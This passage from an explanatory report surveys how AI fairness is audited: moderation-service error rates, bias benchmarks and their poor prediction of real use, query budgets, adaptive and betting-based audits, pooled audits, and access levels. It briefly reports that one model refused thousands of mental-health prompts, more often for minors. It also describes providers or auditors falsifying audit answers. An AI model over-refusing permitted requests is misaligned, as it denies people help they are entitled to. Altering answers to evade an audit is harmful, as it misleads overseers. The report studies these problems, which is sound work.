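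A bigger problem is that about half of the auditors' test data was hateful (59% in HateXplain, judging by the published figures), while most comment sections contain far less hate. The next table applies the error rates from Civil Comments to 1,000 comments and counts mistakes of either kind.

| Hateful comments per 1,000 | Amazon's mistakes | Perspective's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78 | 121 |
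| 20 | 75 | 37 |

Amazon performs better than Perspective on the balanced set, but it would make twice as many mistakes on a site where 2% of comments are hateful. Nearly all of those mistakes would be harmless comments wrongly flagged. Amazon might still be the better choice for a site where catching abuse matters most, because it would miss about two of every 20 hateful comments, while Perspective would miss about four.

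The labels also rest on Hartmann and colleagues' definition of hate speech as an act of discrimination against a group. Perspective estimates toxicity, which is broader, so some of its false positives may be reasonable scores. Some labels are doubtful even under the auditors' definition. When the auditors reread a sample of texts labeled hateful that the services had missed, they judged 7% to 12% harmless, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 12% to 18%.

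They reply that they used only texts on which at least three annotators agreed, and that they chose four datasets so that no single definition would decide the results. This is a good defense of findings that recur across datasets, such as the difficulty of detecting implicit hate, but a weaker defense of a ranking of services, because the best service varied by dataset.

The word swaps avoid this problem because they compare a service's score for a sentence with its own score for a nearly identical one. But some sentences make little sense after the swap. One HateXplain post complains that Muslim immigrants are cheating Christians, and the swapped version says that Christians are cheating Christians. Another repeats the old antisemitic conspiracy theory that Jews run the government, which has no real Christian equivalent, so a service would be right to score the original higher. Some of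 the word pairs are also imperfect, such as "trans" and "straight", since one describes gender and the other sexual orientation.

Hartmann and colleagues anticipated much of this. They used short, explicit sentences and reported results for harmless and hateful ones separately, because a swap is less likely to change anything else in a harmless sentence. They also used templates written to avoid stereotypes. The penalty for LGBTQIA+ words appeared in both the templates and the real posts, so awkward swaps are unlikely to explain it.

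### Independent ratings

A small newspaper can't run five million queries before choosing a moderation service, but one independent tester could run them on behalf of all customers. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest scoring image taggers on a set of defined characteristics, so that developers know in which situations each one is less fair. Similarly, Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to be tested continuously by auditors independent of its maintainers, who would publish the faults they find and what the maintainers change in response.

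A single overall grade would not help customers much. Perspective and Google had almost the same accuracy on ToxiGen (61.6% and 62.7%), but Perspective missed most of the hate, while Google flagged two in five harmless sentences. People running a forum for gay teenagers would need to know how often a service flags the word "gay" in an innocent sentence, while those running a general news site might care more about missed threats. A useful rating would show how often the service misses harmful text and how often it flags harmless text, for each group, and let customers weigh the two.

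To stop providers from training on the rated examples, the tester would have to keep some of them private and replace them regularly. Each rating would also need an expiry date. OpenAI shut down its text-moderation models fourteen months after the last experiment in *Lost in Moderation*, so a customer who chose its service today based on that audit would get a different model.

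## Whether bias tests of language models predict bias in use

A moderation service does the same job for every customer, so a new customer can learn roughly what to expect from an outside rating. But a general-purpose language model may show a bias when one company uses it to screen job applicants and not when another uses it to write bedtime stories. Standard bias tests leave out the customer's instructions and the user's conversation, which supply most of the context.

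AI companies still cite these tests as evidence of progress. For example, Anthropic and Google both described a lower score on BBQ, the test with questions that can't be answered from the accompanying story, as an improvement over their earlier models.

### Short tests and longer writing

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a short test of gender bias predicts what models do in longer writing. The test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and records the probability that the next word is one of 11 male words, such as "he", or one of 11 female words. It covers 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female.

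Lum and colleagues then gave models three more realistic tasks for the same occupations. For accountants, for example, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an accountant who uses an AI product, and a paragraph about an accountant for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts for each task and occupation. They counted a text as male or female according to the majority of its pronouns.

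They used three measures, each averaged over the occupations:

neutrality = |male share − female share|

skew = male share − female share

stereotype = share matching the occupation's majority gender − share going against it

The measures can disagree, as an example with two models and two occupations shows.

| | Male nurses | Male mechanics | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
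| Model A | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Model A follows stereotypes, while model B writes mostly about men regardless of the job. They score the same on neutrality, and each looks unbiased on one of the other two measures.

The next table compares how the short test and each writing task ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order.

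| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. A customer choosing among the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 based on the short test would have picked the middle one, but it was the least biased in only three of the nine comparisons with realistic tasks, which is no better than picking at random.

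With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Its scoring is also debatable, because Lum and colleagues treated the lowest skew as the least biased even when it was negative. A model that wrote almost entirely about women would therefore have been rated the least biased. The results still count against the short test, because a test that reliably predicted bias in these tasks should not have produced four negative correlations out of nine.

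Results on the realistic tasks did not predict one another either. Across nine models, the average rank correlation for each pair of tasks was between 0.04 and 0.18. Like the short test, a test based on bedtime stories is therefore not a general measure of bias. Lum and colleagues say that a teacher who cares about the gender balance of her exercises would need to test for that specific use.

The two extra models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, could be tested only on the writing tasks, which require just ordinary outputs. The short test needs next-word probabilities, which the two models' providers did not give outsiders.

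### Twelve datasets and nine kinds of use

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) compared eight models on twelve datasets from nine areas, including medicine, law, hiring and education. In most of the tests they adapted themselves, they added a phrase such as "Arab female" to an input and checked whether the output changed.

Each dataset has its own measure of bias, so they converted the results to a common scale:

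score = 1 / (1 + e^z), where z = (model's bias − average bias) / standard deviation

A model with average bias scores 0.5, and a higher score is better. The table shows results for five of the models on seven of the datasets.

| Task | Claude 4 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Causes of mental health problems | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
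| Résumé screening | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Human rights cases | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Explanations for students | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Film recommendations | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| BBQ | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

No model did well on every task. GPT-4.1 had the best score of the eight models for film recommendations (0.77) but the worst for identifying the cause of a person's mental health problem from a post (0.10).

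However, these scores only compare a model with the other seven, and the raw results give a different impression. On the mental health task, GPT-4.1's accuracy measure fell slightly whichever group the prompt said the writer belonged to, from 42.5 to between 39.7 and 40.8. The differences between groups were small, with a drop of 2.4 points for men and 2.3 for women. In the film test, its lists for users with and without a stated identity had an overlap of 0.50, which for two lists of ten means that about seven films stayed the same and three changed. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs. A customer might well worry more about the film test, even though the model scored higher on it.

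Mekky and colleagues' résumé test is closer to a real decision. They matched 500 candidates with jobs and asked each model to admit or reject them, with and without a phrase giving the candidate's gender and ethnicity. Claude 4 changed its decision least often, in 9.1% of cases, while the smallest Llama model did so in 37%. An employer would also need to know which groups the changes disadvantaged, because a model can change many decisions without favouring any group overall.

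Some low scores have little to do with bias between groups. DeepSeek scored 0.08 on a second medical dataset, which adds misleading cues to the questions and does not vary the patient's group. Llama 3B refused over 6,200 prompts in another mental health test, especially those that described the writer as a minor. Mekky and colleagues attribute the refusals to the model's safety filter, but point out that refusing some groups more often is a kind of discrimination.

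### What BBQ would have predicted

HALF also allows a comparison between BBQ and tests closer to actual use. Its overall score gives triple weight to areas where bias could do severe harm, such as medicine and hiring, and double weight to those where the harm would be moderate. Mekky and colleagues compare this score with a column labelled "unweighted", which contains each model's BBQ score instead of its mean across the twelve datasets. GPT-4.1 is second in that column and fifth by the weighted score, so a customer who relied on BBQ alone would have overrated it. Mekky and colleagues attribute the fall to the weights, but GPT-4.1 is also fifth on a true unweighted mean, at 48.6 out of 100.

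On the published figures, BBQ's rank correlation with the mean of the other eleven datasets is about 0.7 across the eight models, mainly because the three small Llama models did badly on both. Among the other five, which a customer is more likely to be choosing between, the correlation is zero.

The relationship also varies greatly by task. The eight models ranked in nearly the same order on BBQ as on the résumé test, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation between BBQ and the human rights cases was about −0.7, because the Llama models had the smallest gaps between groups on those cases. The Llama models also did badly at the task, scoring 12% to 26% on accuracy measures, and a model that gets most cases wrong for everyone has less room to treat groups differently.

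Eight models are too few for precise correlations, and BBQ would probably look less useful if all eight were similar in quality. This may be one reason a standard test looks more useful here than in Lum and colleagues' study, whose seven models came from only two families.

### One extra sentence

Even the right task may not be specific enough, because the surrounding text can change the result. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, to fill the blank in sentences like this one:

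"The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair."

The models had to choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for the mechanic. In some runs, the researchers first added a sentence in which the mechanic told the customer that "her" car would be ready in the morning. In other runs, they used "his" instead. The customer's gender is unrelated to the mechanic's, so the added sentence should not affect the choice of pronoun.

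All five models chose "she" for the mechanic much more often after "her". In most models, the masculine version had a smaller effect in the other direction. Unrelated sentences without pronouns usually changed the answers much less.

The extra sentence also changed how the models seemed to be biased. In isolated sentences, four of the five models tended to follow people's stereotypes about which roles are feminine. With the extra sentence, that tendency mostly disappeared, and the customer's pronoun predicted the models' answers better than the stereotype did. An auditor who tested only isolated sentences might recommend a fix for stereotypes about mechanics, when the main problem in a real email is that the model mixes up two people.

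Kumar and colleagues then checked whether each model had a fixed tendency that the extra sentence only raised or lowered. If so, an auditor could measure the change once and correct for it. Their mathematical framework allows for simple patterns such as repeating the last pronoun. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, a fixed tendency could not explain the answers. They conclude that each context has to be tested separately in such cases, and they question whether bias can be tested reliably on a large scale.

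The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. The sentences were artificial, the models were fairly small, and they could only choose between two pronouns. The percentages also count any pair that showed the effect with either order of the two options. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, over a quarter of pairs showed it when the masculine option came first, but only 3% did when the feminine option came first. Some of the instability may come from the multiple-choice format, which most customers don't use. The evidence is much stronger for the simpler finding that an irrelevant sentence can shift the answer.

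### A different year or audience

In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) varied the setting more widely. They started from StereoSet, a standard test that offers a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated option. One item asks whether girls tend to be more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys. Before each item, they added a short introduction stating a country, a year, whether the conversation was gossip or direct speech, and whether the observer was similar to the people concerned. They asked the model which option most people would consider typical.

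In the most detailed version, six models answered 50 items in 360 settings each. For each pair of settings, the table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose the stereotype in the first setting than in the second.

| | Gossip vs direct speech | Dissimilar vs similar observer | 1990 vs 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 6.4 |
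| ERNIE 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 7.0 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

Changes of this size can reverse a comparison between models. Averaged over all the settings, Grok chose the stereotype slightly less often than Claude Haiku (77.7% of the time versus 79.9%). Claude's rate hardly changed with the observer, but Grok's was about 72% with a similar observer and 84%, higher than Claude's, with a dissimilar one.

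The year had a statistically significant effect on four of the six models. In a larger run with 4,229 items and fewer settings, the effect was significant for all eight models tested, ranging from 1.5 to 8 points. Gossip had a less consistent effect and lowered the rate in several of the Llama and Mistral results, so an auditor can't assume that a setting that makes one model worse will also make another worse.

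A model that changes its answer with the date may not be wrong, because a stereotype may really have seemed more typical to most people in 1990. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes, and they do not claim that it predicts harm. Their small hiring experiment has the same problem. GPT-3.5 picked a candidate from Howard University, a historically black university, 20% of the time for a job in 2024 and 2% of the time for one in 1985. But the prompt asked which candidate most hiring managers would prefer, so the answers may accurately describe past discrimination. Neither experiment shows whether an old date on a résumé would change a real recommendation.

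Their practical advice does not depend on settling this. They want testers to report how much a model's results change with each feature of the setting, and customers to look for results that stay stable when the features that vary in their own product change. For example, a company with users in many countries would check the effect of location, and one that processes old documents would check the effect of the year.

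### Real conversations

All of these experiments use prompts that researchers wrote or adapted. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used real ChatGPT conversations to study whether it responds differently to users with different names. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier chats, and Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name.

The paper distinguishes fairness to the user from fairness to the people a model evaluates, such as job candidates. Most earlier research had studied the second kind. The paper suggests that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. HALF's résumé test would not detect a chatbot that gives women weaker help with their applications, and a study of ChatGPT users would not detect an employer's biased screening.

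An outsider can also send one request under several names, but OpenAI had users' actual requests, so it could look for differences in the responses to common ones. An outsider has to guess what people commonly ask, and may mostly test questions that few users ask. When the researchers varied the name artificially, the distribution of ChatGPT's responses changed. Such a difference can be harmless, such as a story with another setting, so someone has to judge which differences matter.

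For part of that work, the researchers used a language model to assess responses for bias, name common tasks and explain differences between sets of responses. This can protect privacy, since the model can process the chats and return only totals and general descriptions. But the model may have learned the same stereotypes as the chatbot and fail to detect them. Comparing a sample of its judgments with those of people from the groups concerned would help to reveal such failures.

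OpenAI could study ChatGPT in this way because it runs both the model and the product. Like any provider, it sees much less of the products that other companies build on the same model. Outsiders can find some real requests in public chat collections such as WildChat, which Lum and colleagues recommend for future tests. But the people in such a collection may have little in common with a particular customer's users.

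### Choosing a test

The strongest practical argument for standard tests is that they take little effort to run. Lum and colleagues' short test needs 40 prompts per model, while their three writing tasks required 3,600 texts from each Llama 2 model. Everyone can also run a standard test in the same way, so a provider can compare a new version with the last one, and a customer can compare many models before building anything. The HALF results suggest that such a test can rule out a very poor model, but they give a customer little reason to choose between good models based on a few points' difference on BBQ.

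A test matched to the customer's use costs more and does little to predict bias in other uses, but it can support a decision about that use. An employer could run the model with its actual instructions on 200 past applications, run it again with only the names changed, and compare the shortlists. Even this would not show what recruiters do with the shortlist. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that conventional evaluations can determine whether an output is accurate or toxic but are poorly suited to studying the human and social factors in real use.

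An outside auditor who doesn't have the employer's instructions to the model can write several plausible versions and report the result for each. Suppose five versions produce gaps between two groups of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 percentage points. The average is 4, which describes none of them well. If the auditor publishes each version with its result, an employer whose own instructions resemble the fifth will know to investigate.

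## How many queries and how much access an audit needs

If an auditor measures gaps of one, two and three percentage points under different instructions, the differences between them may be due only to chance. Telling such gaps apart can take thousands of queries per group.

### The cost of a small margin of error

Suppose an auditor sends a service n randomly chosen inputs from each of two groups. The standard error of the demographic parity gap is

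standard error = √( p(A)(1 − p(A)) / n + p(B)(1 − p(B)) / n )

where p(A) and p(B) are the shares of each group that receive the outcome. About 95% of the time, the measured gap falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. If both shares are near one half, the standard error is √(0.5 / n), so a margin of two percentage points takes

n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,800

queries per group. A margin of one point takes four times as many, about 19,200. Rarer outcomes need fewer. If a service flags about 5% of each group's comments, 900 queries per group give a two-point margin, though that margin would barely distinguish a flag rate of 4% from one of 6%.

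Only harmless inputs count when measuring a gap in false positive rates. The Civil Comments sample in the audit of five moderation services had 65 harmless comments about Latino people. Even with unlimited harmless comments about another group, the margin of error on the gap between the two groups could be as large as 12 percentage points.

An audit needs many more queries when it looks at combinations of attributes. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 groups, which need about 115,000 queries for a two-point margin between any two of them. If one of these groups writes 0.5% of a site's comments, the auditor must search about 960,000 comments to find 4,800 from that group. The 24 groups also form 276 pairs. Even if the service treated everyone alike, about 14 pairs would show a gap outside the 95% margin by chance, so the auditor needs stronger evidence, and more queries,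 before reporting any one pair.

### Choosing each query from the answers so far

Random sampling does not use earlier answers to choose later queries. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is at or above a secret cutoff, and the auditor knows that the rule has this form. If the lender approves an applicant who earns $50,000, the auditor knows it would approve everyone who earns more. The auditor can find the right one of 1,000 possible cutoffs in ten queries by halving the range each time. The auditor can then use the two groups' incomes to calculate the gap in their approval rates without further queries.

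*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) turned this idea into a general method for measuring demographic parity. The auditor starts with every model the company might be using and drops any that contradict an answer to a query. The auditor chooses each new query to leave the least work in the worst case, and can stop once the remaining models nearly agree on the gap, even if they still disagree about individual applicants. If every remaining model gives a gap between 9 and 11 points, the auditor can report 10 and be wrong by at most one point.

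With random sampling, halving the allowed error quadruples the number of queries. For some simple models, an adaptive method needs only a fixed number of extra queries each time the error halves. The best possible version of the method takes too much computation to be practical, so Yan and Zhang also designed an approximate one.

Both versions require the auditor to know the population and the company's model family. If the lender also refused applicants from certain postcodes, the ten queries would give a precise but wrong answer. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) describe Yan and Zhang's algorithm as limited to linear classifiers, which are far simpler than the language models behind many AI services.

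They also point out that an auditor who works out a company's model could copy it. In their alternative, the auditor submits one applicant from each group and learns only the difference between the two decisions. If the lender approves both or refuses both, the difference is zero and the auditor can't tell which happened. The average of these differences still equals the demographic parity gap. An ordinary API returns each decision separately, so a provider would have to build a special interface for this audit.

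### BAFA, step by step

Hartmann and colleagues applied the adaptive approach to language models in the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which estimates the AUC gap. The auditor doesn't know what model the service runs, so BAFA trains substitutes based on BERT, a small open language model.

1. The auditor collects a pool of texts with group labels and correct answers, and sends the service one text for each combination of the two.
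2. BAFA trains two substitutes. Both have to match the service's scores so far to within 0.01, but one has the largest AUC gap that BAFA can find and the other has the smallest.
3. These two gaps are the ends of an interval, and the midpoint is the estimate.
4. BAFA finds the texts that the two substitutes score most differently and sends 16 of them to the service. It adjusts the selection to keep the groups and labels in proportion.
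5. BAFA repeats steps 2 to 4 until half the interval's width is within the error the auditor will accept.

Suppose the two substitutes have gaps of 0.08 and 0.20. The estimate is then 0.14, give or take 0.06. If one substitute scores a comment 0.9 and the other scores it 0.2, the comment is worth sending to the service, because the service's score cannot be close to both. The auditor would probably learn much less from a comment that both substitutes score 0.5.

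Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two models. The first was a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, with an AUC gap of about 0.14 on Civil Comments. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which used short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset to judge how likely each person was to be a professor, with a gap of 0.02 to 0.045 between men and women. The baseline was stratified sampling, which chooses texts at random but keeps each group's share fixed. The table gives the number of queries after which the average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

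| Dataset | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Civil Comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries in the first row but only 1.4 times fewer in the last. The last row also means little. The true gap there was below 0.05, so an auditor could have met the target by reporting a gap of zero without sending any queries.

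BAFA did worse than stratified sampling at the start of the Bias in Bios audit. After 100 queries, its average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. Hartmann and colleagues think this is probably because BERT is so different from GPT-4.1-mini. The classifier in the Civil Comments test was itself a version of BERT, which made it unusually easy to imitate.

A bigger problem is knowing when to stop. Hartmann and colleagues did not use BAFA's stopping rule, because they knew the true gap and could see when the error fell below 0.02. A real auditor has only the interval, which contained the true gap 95% of the time on Civil Comments but only 33% of the time on Bias in Bios. When Hartmann and colleagues tuned the version of BAFA shown in the table, the final interval was on average 0.16 to 0.18 wide, depending on the settings. Half that width is about four times the 0.02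 target, so a typical audit would not have stopped when its estimate became accurate. They advise treating the interval as a rough guide when the substitute and the audited model have different designs, which is usual with a commercial service.

Each BAFA run also takes about four to six hours on a graphics processor. The 5,812 queries saved in the first row would have cost $2.32 at the $0.40 per 1,000 calls that Microsoft charged for moderation. The method makes more sense when a provider limits the number of queries or when each query is expensive, such as a long prompt to a large model.

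### Testing continuously

Providers update their services, so an auditor may want to keep testing one for years. But repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who tests a fair service on new data every month for two years has a 71% chance of at least one.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this with a test that an auditor can check after every query. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that a service flags group A's comments more often than group B's. Each round uses one comment from each group, and

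new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (output for A − output for B))

where the output is 1 for a flagged comment and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If λ is 0.2, the sceptic gains 20% when the service flags only A's comment, loses 20% when it flags only B's, and otherwise breaks even.

If the service flags both groups equally often, the sceptic has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore report a gap as soon as the sceptic reaches $20. If the service flags 40% of group A's comments and 20% of group B's, the sceptic gets there in about 95 rounds. Chugg and colleagues improve on this by using the results so far to set the size and direction of each bet.

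Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. By their formula, halving the gap more than quadruples the expected wait. Tolerating some gap also lengthens the wait, which depends on how far the actual gap exceeds what the auditor allows. Detecting a 6-point gap takes over 36 times as long when the auditor allows 5 points as when the auditor allows none.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Ordinary tests that weren't corrected for repetition sometimes detected an unfair model sooner, but only in settings where they also raised false alarms about half the time or more. The betting test usually detected unfair models faster than the corrected tests did. Its false alarm rate also stayed within the set limit when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

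The method can use records that a customer collected for another purpose, if the auditor knows how those records differ from the population. For example, if people over 60 make up 10% of the population but 40% of the records, each of their results gets a weight of 0.25. An alarm shows only that a gap has existed, not its size or cause. The test may also miss a gap that appears after one update and disappears with the next.

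### Sharing the work among auditors

Hospitals, employers and civil society groups may each have some realistic inputs but too few for a good audit, and privacy rules may prevent them from sharing those inputs. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each organization share only four counts: how many group A inputs it sent to the model, how many of those received the outcome, and the same two numbers for group B.

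The auditors should add up these counts, not average their separate estimates of the gap. Suppose two auditors each test 1,000 comments.

| | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 0 points |
| Second auditor | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 0 points |
| Both together | 140 of 1,000 | 460 of 1,000 | 32 points |

The two auditors' gaps average zero, but across both collections the service flagged 14% of group A's comments and 46% of group B's. The separate counts are still worth publishing because they show that the overall gap comes from differences between the two collections.

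Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors who each held part of the Civil Comments data. When the auditors held similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When the comments were very different, that range grew to 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong.

Pooling lets an auditor who secretly works for the provider distort the result. In one simulation, a model flagged comments that mentioned Muslims 23 points more often than comments that mentioned Christians. Two dishonest auditors among 22 could invent counts that brought the estimated gap below 5 points, the limit for calling the model fair.

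As a defence, Biswas and colleagues have auditors report in rounds and give less weight to anyone whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. In tests on Bias in Bios with 1 to 19 dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones, this cut the share of audits that wrongly passed an unfair model from 97% to 3%. The remaining failures all involved a model with a gap of 6.3 points, just over the limit. The simulated dishonest auditors kept changing their counts to cancel out the honest counts. An auditor who told the same lie in every round would be harder to catch, but couldn't adjust the lie as honest results came in.

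### The dispute over access

All these methods assume black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets auditors see the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, the provider's own test results and deployment details.

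They give several reasons why queries are not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures, and their results depend on which inputs they choose. Auditors also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A system may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model and lets auditors look for problems before they occur in practice. It also carries fewer risks than deeper access, which providers resist because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in use, but this holds only if the provider treats auditors' queries like any others and the auditor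 reproduces the customer's settings.

The two papers are compatible, since the second also covers when auditors need stronger access. The access a fairness audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. A demographic parity gap is a difference between outputs, so an auditor can measure it with queries alone. Finding its cause may require access to the model's internals or training data, though neither would reveal a customer's threshold.

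### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to quantify the dispute. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with fairness gaps of different sizes on artificial data. They then trained another neural network to act as the auditor, estimating each classifier's demographic parity gap from a set of queries and the classifier's responses. The table shows how much the auditor's average error fell as they gave it more of each resource.

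| Resource | Range tested | Fall in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4 to 100 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing power (size of the auditing network) | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access | Predictions only, up to all internal layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The figure for queries applies to auditing networks with at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access helped little because the gap can be calculated from the outputs alone.

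Access mattered much more for detecting altered answers. In this test, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditing network given only yes-or-no predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Adding the score behind each prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more, to an average of only about 0.69 even with full access.

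These experiments differ greatly from an audit of a commercial service. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the auditing network learned from 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps were known, which no real auditor would have. The benefit of computing power also depends on this set-up, because an auditor who subtracts one group's average from the other's needs almost no computing power.

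The range of queries was also small. With 50 yes-or-no predictions per group and rates near one half, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so extra queries were bound to help. With 4,800 per group, the error would already be small, and deeper access could do little to reduce it.

Goyal and colleagues did use large language models for a third task, detecting lies. An auditing network given one internal layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one given 3,000 conversations but no internal layers (average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.90). But on kinds of lies it had not been trained to detect, even a network with full access and the most data averaged an AUC of only 0.67. The value of access measured in one audit may therefore not hold in another.

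The results are a reason not to require access to internal layers for every fairness audit. They don't contradict Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access, because none of the three tasks gave the auditor training data, documentation or deployment records.

### The inputs an auditor needs first

Every method here, whatever level of access it requires, assumes that the auditor has suitable inputs to send and knows which group each one belongs to.

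| Method | Correct answers needed? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Only for error rates | Inputs drawn from the real population |
| Yan and Zhang's method | No | A known population and a known family of models |
| BAFA | Yes | A representative pool and substitutes that can imitate the service |
| Betting test | Only for error rates | Representative inputs, or known weights |
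| Pooled counts | Only for error rates | Inputs that together match the population |

A margin of error covers only chance in drawing inputs from the pool. Suppose a service has a 3-point gap on the auditor's pool and a 9-point gap on a customer's site. With 4,800 queries per group, the auditor would report a gap of about 3 points, give or take 2. With 19,200 per group, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, but the estimate would be no closer to the customer's figure. Extra queries also don't correct wrong group labels, such as errors made when inferring groups from names.

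Saving queries can increase the work of preparing inputs. The version of BAFA that Hartmann and colleagues tested needs correct labels for its whole pool of about 50,000 comments. At 30 seconds per comment, labeling them would take one person about 417 hours. An auditor using stratified sampling could label only the 5,956 comments sent to the service, which would take about 50 hours. Auditors can avoid this work by using public datasets, which come with labels.

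## Checking that the audited service is the one customers use

An audit describes the answers that a service gave the auditor on certain dates. Customers may get different answers if the provider has since changed the model, or if it treated the auditor's queries differently from theirs.

### How much commercial services change

For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same inputs to commercial speech, text and image services two or three times between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Some services got worse. The accuracy of Everypixel's image tagger, for example, fell by more than 20% on a large set of photographs. Services that read emotions from faces hardly changed.

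An update can make a service more accurate and less fair. Google's speech service recognised 30.1% of spoken digits in one test in 2020 and 54.3% in 2021, but the gap in accuracy between American, French and German accents widened. Microsoft's image tagger also became more accurate while its gender gap grew. Chen and colleagues, however, describe the gaps between groups as consistent over time across all the services. An old finding is therefore a reasonable guide to where a gap probably still exists, but it doesn't reliably show the gap's current size.

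Many of a service's answers can change even when its overall accuracy changes little. The accuracy of IBM's speech service on the spoken digits rose from 74.7% to 78.0% between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its answers changed. Confidence scores can change too. When Microsoft's speech service gave the same answer in both years, its confidence was on average 0.32 higher in 2021, on a scale from 0 to 1, although its accuracy had fallen slightly. A customer who has people check every answer below a fixed confidence level could have had far fewer answers checked after the update.

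Perspective's scores also shifted. By September 2020, researchers had built a collection of about 100,000 sentences, including 25,000 that Perspective scored at 0.75 or above. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the collection in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), and only 5,228 sentences scored 0.75 or above. A site that kept the same threshold of 0.75 would have removed about a fifth as many of these sentences as before.

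A shift like this can create or remove a gap between groups, though Pozzobon and colleagues did not compare groups. In the earlier example with twenty harmless comments, a site with a threshold of 0.55 removed two comments from group A and five from group B. If an update lowered every score by 0.2, the same site would remove one from each.

The shift also affected HELM, a public ranking of language models that used Perspective to measure toxicity. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' old texts, but one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd out of 37. Perspective's maintainers had said they could not tell users about every update.

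### Tests for a changed model

Repeating a full fairness audit every day would be expensive, so researchers have developed cheap tests that show when a language model has changed. An auditor can run one continuously and repeat the audit when the test signals a change.

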